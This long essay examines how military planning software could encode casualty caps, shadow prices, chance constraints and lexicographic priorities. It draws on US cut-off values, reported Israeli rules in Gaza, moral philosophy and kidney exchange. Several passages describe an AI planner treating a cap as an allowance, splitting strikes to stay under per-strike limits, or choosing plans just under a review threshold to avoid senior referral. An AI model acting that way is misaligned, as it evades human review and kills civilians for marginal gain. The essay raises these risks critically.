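The discount factor γ should be 1 for casualties. If it were 0.99 per day, a death on day 100 would count as only 0.37 of a death, and a long campaign could stay under a cap of 20 while killing many more than 20 people. Setting γ to 1 causes no difficulty when the operation has a fixed length.

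A linear programme like Zhang and Shah's can solve the problem. Its variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies are called an occupation measure, and each cap limits a simple sum over them. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to recover a policy from the frequencies by division. If the best solution has the force reaching a bridge 0.8 times on average and attacking from there 0.6 times, the policy is to attack at the bridge with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent.

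When there is a single choice among five plans, the frequencies are just the probabilities $x_1$ to $x_5$ of picking each plan:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & 36x_1+36x_2+42x_3+48x_4+83x_5\\
\text{North:}\quad & 30x_1+2x_2+18x_3+14x_4+40x_5\le 20\\
\text{South:}\quad & 2x_1+30x_2+16x_3+14x_4+40x_5\le 20\\
\text{Town:}\quad & 4x_1+4x_2+8x_3+20x_4+3x_5\le 10
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. A coin toss between Plans 1 and 2 does better than Plan 3, since it gives each unit 16 expected deaths and the town 4, for a total of 36. As *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes, the best policy under constraints can be random. Designers who want Plan 3 have to require every *x* to be 0 or 1. This is easy with five plans, but it can make a problem with thousands of linked choices very slow to solve.

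### The exchange rate inside a cap

Another method puts a price on each cap. Let $D_N$ be the expected deaths in North unit, $d_N$ its cap and λ the price. The software looks for the plan with the lowest value of

$$\text{total expected deaths}+\lambda\,(D_N-d_N)$$

It raises λ if North is over its cap, lowers λ if North is under, and tries again.

Suppose that Plan 2 is unavailable because only North has the engineers to lead the attack, that North's cap is 24, and that λ changes by 0.02 for each death over or under the cap. At λ = 0 the software picks Plan 1, which puts North six deaths over its cap, so λ rises to 0.12. After five such rounds λ reaches 0.60 and the software switches to Plan 3. North is now six deaths under, so λ falls to 0.48 and the software returns to Plan 1. From then on it alternates between the two plans, and North's deaths average 24. λ stays around 0.5 because the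 two plans tie at that value. Leaving out the constant $\lambda d_N$, Plan 1 scores 36 + 15 = 51 and Plan 3 scores 42 + 9 = 51.

That quantity is the cap's shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if someone relaxed the constraint. The next table shows how much the best achievable result worsens as North's cap tightens, assuming Plan 2 is unavailable, the planner may mix plans, and no other caps apply.

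| North's cap | Best mix | North | South | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Plan 1 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 24 | Half Plan 1, half Plan 3 | 24 | 9 | 6 | 39 |
| 18 | Plan 3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 42 |
| 16 | Half Plan 3, half Plan 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 45 |
| 14 | Plan 4 | 14 | 14 | 20 | 48 |

As North's cap falls from 30 to 18, each death spared in North adds half a death to the total, because 1.5 people die elsewhere, most of them in South unit. Below 18, this increase in total deaths per death spared, called the cap's shadow price, triples to 1.5. Each death spared in North then leads to three more deaths in the town and half a death fewer in South. A cap therefore implies a rate at which deaths in one group are exchanged for deaths in others, and whoever lowers North's cap from 18 to 14 has accepted a worse rate, perhaps without having calculated it.

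The software calculates these rates anyway, so designers could print them beside the caps. Some designers already interpret such rates this way for less serious matters. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from a database of linked facts, where the rate for the text budget is the accuracy gained from one more token, a small unit of text.

Raising a cap does not always save lives. If Plan 2 is still unavailable and the original caps of 20, 20 and 10 apply, the best mix uses Plan 3 five times in six and Plan 1 otherwise. The town then has 7.3 expected deaths, so raising its cap above 10 would save nobody.

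If the planner has to pick one plan outright, lowering a group's cap raises expected deaths in jumps. Lowering North's cap from 30 to 29.9 rules out Plan 1 and adds six expected deaths, and lowering it further to 18 adds no more.

### Expected deaths and actual deaths

The coin toss between Plans 1 and 2 satisfies every cap on average, but one unit faces 30 expected deaths whichever way the coin lands. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which concerns AI agents with spending limits, raises a similar objection to limits on expected cost, which don't directly express whether each request stays within budget.

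Designers can instead require every plan the lottery might select to meet the caps. This brings back Plan 3 and adds six expected deaths. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), a paper on software that decides which information is worth acquiring, uses the term "randomisation gap" for this kind of difference between a hard budget and an average one.

For a series of decisions, *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes a limit that must hold from the start and from every situation the policy could reach. A limit of 20 would therefore forbid the coin toss, because if the coin lands on Plan 1, North's expected deaths from then on are 30. However, the limit covers only future deaths, so a unit that lost 15 soldiers yesterday could face another 20 expected deaths today. The paper allows a different limit in each state, so a planner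 that records losses could reduce today's limit to five.

Actual deaths will also differ from expected deaths under a single plan. Suppose the town's deaths under Plan 3 follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, with a mean of 8. They exceed 10 about 18 per cent of the time. If every North soldier has an independent 18 per cent risk of dying, North loses more than 20 people about a quarter of the time. Plan 3 meets all the caps in expectation but would still often break one in practice.

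Designers who care about actual deaths can limit the probability of a breach. In the notation of *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), with discounting left out, this is

$$P(\text{deaths in group } i\le d_i)\ge 1-\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the breach probability that the designers will tolerate. If they allow a 5 per cent chance of more than ten deaths in the town, its expected deaths can't be higher than about 6.2, and Plan 3 fails. They would have to raise the cap to 13 to let it through. The planner also needs to remember how many people have died so far, because a risk that is acceptable with none dead may not be with nine.

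A limit on how often breaches happen ignores how large they are. Suppose a variant of Plan 3 carries a 10 per cent chance that a shell hits a shelter and kills 80 people, and otherwise no one in the town dies. Expected deaths are still 8, and the chance of more than ten deaths falls from 18 per cent to 10 per cent, so the variant is safer by this measure. One remedy is to cap the average number of deaths in the worst tenth of outcomes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. This average is about 13 for the original plan and 80 for the variant. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) lists several methods that apply this measure, or a limit on how often breaches happen, to a series of decisions.

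Strict limits may rule out every plan. If the unit caps stay at 20 and the town's cap of 10 comes with a 5 per cent limit on breaches, all five plans fail. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, face the same problem with software that learns while it runs. They limit the gap between two groups' results, and the software treats a policy as fair only if the gap would stay within that limit even if one group's result were at the top of its likely range and the other's at the bottom. When no policy passes, the software falls back on one that the designers already know to be fair. They prove that, with high probability, the software will never break the limit while it learns.

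An army seldom has a safe fallback, apart from calling off the attack. Capping only the gap in casualties between groups would be a poor substitute for capping each group's casualties, because Plan 5 has a gap of zero even though 40 soldiers die in each unit.

### The US cut-off value

US forces used a casualty limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. A commander who expected a strike to kill more civilians than this number usually needed approval from someone more senior, in some cases the president.

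Defense Daily traces the idea of a casualty cap to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar. Lt. Gen. Chuck Wald, who commanded the air forces, wanted to strike, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped him because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set caps in advance. Peter Gersten, a retired colonel who headed the Predator cell that day, says the purpose was to have a figure so that the lawyers "could be told to stand down". If the cap was six and there were four bystanders, the general could fire. On this account, the cap began at least partly as a way to get strikes approved.

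The values were classified, so most of what is known comes from leaks and retired officers. The table draws on Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian casualties are not inevitable*.

| War or target | Reported cut-off value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 | Defense Daily |
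| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Most targets during much of the Obama administration | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Critical ISIS targets, December 2016 | Up to 10 | Los Angeles Times |

A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", not whether it could go ahead. It is less clear how much the extra approval added. Gersten, who later helped run operations against ISIS, describes waking Gen. Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians. He says that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

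The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that they were neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who now advises PAX, offers a better reason, that a limit means little when nobody has checked the forecasts it applies to. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects to very low limits because he thinks a limit of zero prolongs a war and gives an enemy like ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

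Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, thought removing the values was a mistake. He told Defense Daily there was "strong evidence" that lower values led to less harm to civilians, because they made the message from the top clear. *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) reports that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm doesn't mention the values. Rules of engagement are classified, and even the 2018 change attracted little attention, so the public may not hear about later changes for years.

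### The limits reported in Gaza

In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation into Israel's rules of engagement in Gaza, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars with Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Israeli officers could usually strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. As a result, the army could bomb low-ranking militants at home, among their families and neighbours, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

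Common Dreams reports that an order of 8 October also set a daily limit, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and describes the order as removing an earlier limit. Reuters says the army removed the daily limit. Most likely, the army set the limit of 500 and then abolished it, though neither summary gives the order of events. A few times, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger about 100 civilians. The army tightened its rules again in November.

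The IDF told the New York Times that its rules had changed but that it had consistently followed the law. In a longer reply, it denied giving officers "sweeping authority" to endanger 20 civilians in every strike (IDF, 2025). It wrote that its thresholds determine which level of command must approve an attack, and that every commander still has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive. It also denied ever authorising an attack that was expected to endanger more than 100 people and "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". That denial does not cover attacks that also had another aim, such as killing other militants or destroying a tunnel.

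The Israeli army said its strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 killed a Hamas battalion commander and collapsed tunnels beneath the buildings. Airwars counted at least 126 dead civilians. Lattimer argues that the army must have expected a very high toll because the camp was so crowded and the bombs so large. He concludes that it tolerated several times as many civilian deaths as the United States or Britain had in any operation against ISIS. His inference is reasonable, but it rests on what planners should have foreseen, because the army has not published its forecast.

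### A trigger for review or an accepted level of harm

Wald, the general whom the lawyer overruled in 2001, and Geoffrey Corn, a former US military lawyer, have since defended such thresholds in The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*. They argue that a threshold is a precaution because it sends the riskier decisions to commanders with more experience and better information. The threshold does not determine whether an attack is lawful. They also complain that the New York Times left out the many attacks that commanders called off.

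Critics fear that a cap becomes an accepted level of harm. Lattimer mentions the worry that cut-off values obscured the duty to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and might even serve as a licence to kill. Psychologists have found that people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, even a poor one, and call this anchoring. An officer who knows the limit is 20 might regard 12 civilian deaths as moderate, when he might otherwise have looked for a way to avoid any.

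Gersten's recollections support the critics, since he says the number was meant to quiet the lawyers and the higher commander never refused. Woods's evidence gives some support to each side. If civilian deaths fall when the limit is low, a low limit is worth having, but this also suggests that commanders are guided by the number, as the critics say. Removing the number has a drawback too. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without one, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

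The criticism is stronger for software. Suppose a planner maximises the probability of destroying a target, with a cap of ten civilian deaths and no other term for civilians. It will choose a strike that has a 95 per cent chance of success and kills nine civilians over one that has a 94 per cent chance and kills none, because deaths below the cap don't affect its objective. An officer with the same cap still has a legal duty to minimise harm, and most officers would be appalled at killing nine people for one percentage point. The planner has only its objective, so it will choose a plan that kills up to ten civilians for any increase in the chance of success.

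Designers can fix this by putting deaths in the objective as well as under a cap. The planner in the five-plan case, for example, chooses the plan with the fewest total deaths among those that meet the caps. Adding only a civilian cap to a CONCORD-type planner would still leave civilian deaths out of its objective, which rewards destroyed targets and surviving aircraft.

Corn's version is also easy to program because the planner only has to refer any plan above the threshold to a senior commander instead of deleting it. But if the objective also rewards speed, and referral takes time, the planner will tend to favor plans that come in just under the threshold. Some of them will be under it only because the forecast is too low. A senior commander should therefore also see a sample of the plans below the threshold.

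### Why a limit per strike does not limit a campaign

A cap of 10 deaths per strike permits 500 deaths in 50 strikes. The Los Angeles Times essay applies the same calculation to the war against ISIS. The coalition acknowledged 4,589 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2016, so a cap of 10 throughout the year would have permitted 45,890 civilian deaths, more than the usual estimate of the number of ISIS fighters. The essay notes that the coalition killed far fewer civilians, citing an Airwars minimum of 2,831. Most strikes were evidently nowhere near the cap, probably because the people planning them worked to keep deaths down. If an AI planner replaced those people and treated the cap as an allowance, the death toll could come closer to the larger figure.

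The law doesn't cap total casualties either. The IDF points out that the laws of armed conflict set no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes, and proportionality applies to each attack. Lattimer quotes a description of the thousands of civilian deaths in Mosul and Raqqa as "death by a thousand proportional strikes". Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* recounts how the New York Times used Airwars data to show the effect of the new rules in Gaza. In October 2023 alone, 136 strikes each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many such strikes as Airwars had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. Together, those strikes killed at least 2,040 people.

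A limit per strike also depends on what counts as one strike. Under a cap of ten expected deaths, a planner could not order an attack expected to kill 18 people, but it could order two attacks an hour apart that are each expected to kill nine. The cap can even increase total deaths, since it forbids a single strike that would kill 12 people and end a battle but allows five strikes that would kill ten people each without ending it.

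A daily limit resets each day, so the total number of people put in danger can keep growing throughout a campaign. If each strike endangers 20 civilians, a daily limit of 500 allows 25 strikes a day and lets 15,000 people be put in danger over 30 days. The planner therefore needs a cap for the whole campaign, with the remaining allowance recorded in the state. Researchers call this a budgeted Markov decision process. The standard version limits only the expected total, so the planner also needs a limit on the probability of exceeding the cap.

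A campaign cap also changes which strikes are worth carrying out, because each death leaves less of the allowance for later strikes. Suppose strike A is worth 10 points of military value and is expected to kill ten civilians, while strike B is worth 8 points and is expected to kill one. Both meet a cap of ten per strike, so a planner that counts only military value picks A. If the planner also subtracts half a point per expected death, as the campaign cap's shadow price, A is worth 5 points and B is worth 7.5, so it picks B. This penalty rises as the allowance runs out. Once the allowance is used up, the planner can't recommend any strike that endangers a civilian, even one that would prevent a massacre, unless someone with the authority raises the cap.

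## Putting some protections ahead of everything else

A casualty cap limits the deaths in a group, but below the limit it lets the planner trade those deaths for other gains. Some people want stronger protection for civilians, under which no benefit to soldiers could justify an avoidable civilian death. Programmers can express this as a lexicographic order, a ranking of objectives in which the planner uses a lower objective only to choose between plans that tie on every higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letters of two words affect their order only when the first letters match.

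### How a planner works through a ranking

The planner finds the best achievable result on the top objective and discards every plan that falls short of it. It then does the same for the next objective among the remaining plans, and so on down the list. Leximin has the same structure but ranks people instead of objectives, from most to least endangered.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the formal definition. If *u* and *v* are the lists of scores for two plans, with higher scores better, then

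$$u>_{\text{lex}}v\quad\text{if, for some }k,\quad u_1=v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1}=v_{k-1}\ \text{ and }\ u_k>v_k$$

Suppose the planner puts the town first and the soldiers second, and scores each group as minus its expected deaths. Plan 5 scores (−3, −80) and Plan 1 scores (−4, −32). The planner chooses Plan 5 because −3 is higher than −4, and it never compares the soldiers' scores. Plan 5 has one fewer expected death in the town than Plan 1, but 48 more among the soldiers.

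As with leximin, a difference of a hundredth of a death would settle the choice. Forecasts are rarely exactly equal, so the lower objectives would almost never affect it.

Strict rankings, also called lexicographic orderings, are common in robotics. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reviews ways of handling conflicting rules, such as when a car can avoid a crash only by entering a bike lane, and finds lexicographic ordering among the most widely used. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) extends it to many vehicles moving at once.

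### Allowing some slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, thought a strict order too rigid, because it rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving. Their planner accepts some slack, a loss on a higher objective that it will tolerate before considering lower ones. Let $A_i(s)$ be the actions still available in state *s* when the planner reaches objective *i*, and let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected total score on that objective after action *a*. The planner keeps the actions

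$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s):\ \max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Big\}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the loss the planner accepts in a single decision. If it accepts this loss in every decision, the losses add up to $\eta_i+\gamma\eta_i+\gamma^2\eta_i+\dots=\eta_i/(1-\gamma)$. To keep the total within a slack of $\delta_i$, Wray and colleagues set $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of one death, the planner may accept a loss of only 0.01 of a death per decision. A planner that counts future deaths in full has a discount factor of 1, so the formula allows no loss in any decision. In an operation with a fixed number of decisions, designers could divide the total slack by that number instead.

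The researchers tested the method on street maps of ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself on main roads. The planner put travel time first for an attentive driver and fatigue first for a tired one, with ten seconds of slack on the expected travel time. On a map of part of Boston, it chose a more direct route for the attentive driver and a longer one for the tired driver, on roads where the car could drive itself. On the New York map, the method took only 12 per cent longer to compute than a planner using a weighted sum.

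The table shows the effect of slack in the five-plan case when the town comes first. The last two columns give the plan chosen under each of two possible second objectives.

| Slack on the town's deaths | Plans kept | Fewest soldiers' deaths | Lowest maximum risk to a soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Plan 5 | Plan 5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | Plans 1 and 2 | Plans 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Plans 1 and 2 | Plan 3 |
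| 17 | All | Plan 4 | Plan 4 |

Designers who set the slack are therefore choosing how to trade residents' lives against soldiers' lives. If they raise it from zero to one, they have decided that saving 48 soldiers justifies one more resident's death, a kind of judgement that strict priority was supposed to rule out.

A slack is also a cruder way to express that judgement than a weight. Suppose the only alternative to Plan 5 is a plan that kills four residents and 79.9 soldiers. With a slack of one, the planner chooses the alternative, although an extra resident dies to save a tenth of a soldier. If the alternative killed 4.1 residents and ten soldiers, the planner would reject it, although it would save 70 soldiers. Designers can fix the first fault by making total deaths the second objective, so that residents' deaths still count within the slack, but the second fault remains however they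 define the lower objectives.

### Thresholds

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that slacks small enough for Wray and colleagues' guarantee are usually too tight to express what people want. They study thresholds instead. For a driver, a slack might allow a trip to take up to 20 per cent more time than the fastest route, while a threshold might require arrival within 30 minutes.

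For every objective except the last, the planner replaces the forecast deaths $D_i$ with $\max(D_i,\tau_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is the threshold. It then compares the plans lexicographically. All plans at or below a threshold tie on that objective, so the planner compares them on the next one.

With a threshold of four deaths in the town, the planner keeps Plans 1, 2 and 5, as it does with a slack of one. The two rules give different results if conditions get worse. Suppose an epidemic makes wounds harder to treat, and ten more residents die under every plan. The lowest toll in the town is now 13, so a slack of one still allows Plans 1 and 2. But no plan meets the threshold of four, so the planner goes back to minimising residents' deaths and picks Plan 5.

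Unlike ordinary caps, thresholds are ranked by importance, which matters when no plan can meet them all. Suppose the designers want at most five deaths in the town and no soldier at more than 20 per cent risk. If the town's limit ranks first, the planner keeps Plans 1, 2 and 5, then picks Plan 1 or 2 because their 30 per cent risk is closest to the soldiers' limit. If the soldiers' limit ranks first, it keeps Plans 3 and 4, then picks Plan 3 because it kills fewer residents. Tercan and Prabhu explain that software can solve this as a series of problems with caps, adding the caps in order of importance until no plan satisfies them.

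Learning a thresholded ranking by trial and error is less reliable. The usual method adapts Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, but the adapted version is no longer guaranteed to converge on the best policy. Tercan and Prabhu found that it fails on a common kind of task, in which the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower ones concern the route taken. Many military missions have this form. Earlier research showed that the method also leaves out rewards already received, so a planner using it would not count earlier deaths towards the threshold.

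### When a single score is not enough

If a planner combines residents' and soldiers' deaths into one score, no finite weight on residents' deaths will put residents first for every possible set of plans. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) explains that a large enough weight does work when costs are whole numbers. With 200 soldiers at risk, a weight of 201 ensures that one resident's death outweighs any difference in soldiers' deaths. But expected deaths can be fractions. For a difference of 0.001 expected deaths among residents to outweigh the deaths of 200 soldiers, the weight must exceed 200,000, and a smaller difference would need a larger weight still.

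Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to an axiom of standard decision theory called continuity. Under this axiom, if someone prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, some gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy the other axioms, but not continuity, can still be represented by a list of numbers compared lexicographically, instead of a single number.

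Their own contribution is a simple condition under which continuity fails. They call it Safety First. It supposes an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. For all safe gambles *p* and *q*, and every probability ε above zero,

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q$$

Suppose *p* is better than *q*. The gamble on the left is then better than *q* if it carries no chance of $o^\dagger$, and worse if it carries any. No probability of $o^\dagger$ makes the two equally good, so continuity fails. Someone with these preferences compares plans by their probability of avoiding $o^\dagger$, and breaks ties by how good the plans are otherwise. When future rewards are discounted, a planner with these preferences always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, whereas a planner with caps may need to choose randomly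 between Plans 1 and 2.

This condition suits a disaster that ends everything, but it fits civilian deaths poorly. If $o^\dagger$ is the death of any resident and their risks are independent, the planner picks Plan 5, under which the chance that no resident dies is 4.9 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under Plan 1. Once a resident has died, the worst outcome has happened and nothing later affects the ranking, so the planner treats one death and a hundred as equally bad. Programmers who want to put civilians first should rank plans by the expected number of deaths, which the more general version of the theory allows.

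Shakerinava and colleagues accept that cases where objectives can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. They add that a single score may be enough when the situation is known and fixed. For these five plans, a weight of 49 reproduces the strict order.

### The moral case for strict priority

Rawls put his principles of justice in a strict order. Equal basic liberties come first, and a society may not give them up in return for greater wealth, even for its poorest members. However, Rawls thought this priority held only in reasonably favourable conditions, which are rare in a war zone. He also saw that the lower principles never apply unless the higher ones make definite demands that a society can fully meet. A society can give everyone freedom of speech and then turn to incomes, but an army can nearly always reduce the risk to civilians a little further, so a planner told to minimise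 that risk may never consider the risk to its soldiers. If anything, Rawls's reasoning supports setting a threshold for civilian risk that the planner can meet before it turns to soldiers.

Another argument appeals to rights. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are limits on what anyone may do to a person for other people's benefit, not goals to promote. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* illustrates the difference with lying. On such a view, you ought not to tell a lie even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later.

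If this is right, minimising civilian deaths is the wrong way to encode civilians' rights. A planner with that objective would deliberately bomb one village if doing so spared two. Programmers should instead make the planner discard every plan that directs an attack at civilians before it ranks the rest. None of the five plans has to involve such an attack, so respect for rights doesn't by itself favour Plan 5.

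Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* explains why no amount of benefit could outweigh a serious wrong. In his example, torturing a child would secure a whole society's happiness. He suggests that the moral value of doing good depends on not having done wrong to achieve it, so the happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture. This is plausible for torture, but it is less clear that sparing 48 soldiers loses its value because one more resident is expected to die by accident.

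### Small risks that add up

Strict moral rules are hard to apply when nobody knows whether an action will break them. A rule against any risk of killing an innocent person would forbid driving a friend to the airport. The natural alternative is to forbid only risks above some level, such as 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith raised a well-known objection to this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006).

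In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop them is to shoot them. You may shoot a skier who is doing it on purpose, but never one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is below the 5 per cent limit, so both seem permissible. The chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

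$$1-0.96^2=7.84\%$$

The rule therefore permits each shot when judged separately, even though it forbids the two together. It would also forbid firing a single bullet that could hit both skiers, while allowing two bullets with the same effect. As with a cap on each strike, a planner could get round the limit by splitting up an operation. If each of 50 strikes had an independent 4 per cent chance of killing a civilian, the chance of at least one civilian death would be 87 per cent.

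David Enoch and two colleagues replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to the risk each person faces. Their rule permits shooting both skiers, because neither has more than a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports two objections: several small risks to the same person can add up to more than the limit, and the rule favours spreading danger over a crowd. With a 5 per cent limit, a planner could expose each of the 400 residents to a 4.9 per cent risk, with 19.6 expected deaths, but could not expose even one resident to a 6 per cent risk.

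Tarsney defends judging each choice separately and offers a way to derive the limit. He argues that one should never choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value, and more likely to reach some level. In simple cases, this forbids an act once the chance that it is wrong reaches 50 per cent. He admits that this seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and says that other principles could demand more caution. He also concedes that his view has a strange result for the skiers. If the only way to stop them were to shoot them with a single bullet, you would have to let all 20 victims die, even though shooting the skiers separately would have been permissible.

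Lee-Stronach proves that rules with a fixed limit on risk can't meet all the conditions he thinks an adequate rule should meet, but two other rules can. One is a lexicographic rule that minimizes the expected wrong before considering anything else. It has no limit below which risks are ignored, but the encyclopedia calls it "implausibly fanatical" because it accepts any other loss to reduce the chance of a wrong.

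The other rule caps the total value of the good an action does. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives adds at most 100 points, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving lives can then never justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent of doing so. The cap is a drawback for a military planner, because saving another soldier adds almost nothing once the total is near it.

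A planner that ranks plans by expected deaths avoids the skiers problem. Two independent 4 per cent risks of one death add up to 0.08 expected deaths, however the planner divides the operation. The problem returns if the planner gets a new slack for every decision, so Wray and colleagues divide a total slack among the decisions.

### How researchers softened strict priority in kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney they can't accept. Kidney exchanges let such pairs swap donors. The swaps form cycles, or chains that begin with a donor who has no patient of their own. Highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, wait about three times as long as other patients. Software that maximises the number of transplants tends to leave them unmatched.

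McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, studied how many transplants would be lost by putting hard-to-match patients first. In a standard theoretical model with many possible matches, the loss was never more than 2/33 of all transplants, or about 6 per cent. But they proved that in the worst case, strict priority can lose almost all of them. For example, if a donor can either give to one hard-to-match patient or start a chain of 20 transplants for others, putting that patient first loses 19 transplants out of 20.

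Their remedy is a hybrid rule. Let $u_H$ be the benefit to highly sensitised patients and $u_L$ the benefit to the rest. Policymakers set a number Δ, and the software maximises

$$u_\Delta=\begin{cases}u_L+u_H-\Delta & \text{if } u_L-u_H>\Delta\\ 2u_H & \text{if } |u_L-u_H|\le\Delta\\ u_L+u_H+\Delta & \text{if } u_H-u_L>\Delta\end{cases}$$

When the two groups' benefits are within Δ of each other, the rule counts only the benefit to hard-to-match patients and uses the other group's benefit to break ties. When the gap is larger, it counts everyone's benefit equally. With two groups, the rule never gives up more than 2Δ of the total benefit.

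McElfresh and Dickerson tested the hybrid rule on 314 real exchanges that the United Network for Organ Sharing ran between 2010 and 2016. They varied the maximum chain length, and they set the chance that a planned transplant would go ahead at values from 10 to 100 per cent. They compared the hybrid with a rule that guarantees hard-to-match patients a share of the most transplants they could receive, and with one that gives their transplants extra weight.

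With Δ at a tenth of the maximum total, the hybrid rule kept the loss within the guaranteed 20 per cent. But when transplants were likely to fall through, hard-to-match patients sometimes got nothing. The share rule, set at 10 per cent, always delivered at least that share, but its worst-case loss grew as transplants became less reliable. Reaching hard-to-match patients often takes longer cycles and chains, which are more likely to fail. The weighted rule guaranteed neither a limit on the loss nor a minimum share for hard-to-match patients.

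The share rule is a form of slack, and its results show a general limitation of slack. A slack of one death in the town limits how many more residents may die, but not how many soldiers may die to protect the rest. The hybrid rule limits the total loss but gives the protected group no guarantee. If the town is the favoured group and each death counts as a benefit of −1, the hybrid rule picks Plans 1 and 2 of the five when Δ is below 75, and Plan 5 once Δ reaches 77.

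Kidney programmes still use strict rankings, though they differ in what they put first. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) reports that many programmes optimise several objectives in order of priority, and that Spain's uses four. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) instead makes fairness between groups a constraint, and finds a relatively small loss of efficiency in simulations. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) avoids any loss by choosing at random among only the best sets of exchanges, with the odds set to make patients' chances as fair as possible. A military planner that put minimising total deaths first could choose between Plans 1 and 2 in the same way.

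## Assigning dangerous tasks by lot

A planner that rates Plans 1 and 2 as equally good can toss a coin to choose between them. Before the coin lands, every soldier has a 16 per cent risk, the residents' risk stays at 1 per cent, and the expected number of deaths stays at 36. The toss is safer than Plan 3 for North's soldiers and the residents, and no more dangerous for South's soldiers.

The prioritarian sum, applied ex ante, strongly favours the toss. A soldier's squared risk is 0.16² = 0.0256, while 0.30² and 0.02² average 0.0452. The sum of squares therefore falls from 9.08 under Plan 1 to 5.16, and the score is

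$$36+5.16k$$

The toss beats choosing any one plan outright when *k* is between 0 and 50. At 50, Plan 4 does equally well. Once *k* exceeds 12.5, a lottery that also gives Plan 4 a small chance does better than the toss, although it includes the residents in the draw. A maximin planner prefers Plan 4 to the toss because Plan 4's highest risk is lower, at 14 per cent.

These figures apply only until the coin is tossed. Afterwards, one unit faces a 30 per cent risk and can expect to lose 30 soldiers, just as if the planner had chosen it directly. The case for tossing a coin depends on whether it matters to the soldiers in that unit that they had a chance of being spared.

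### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

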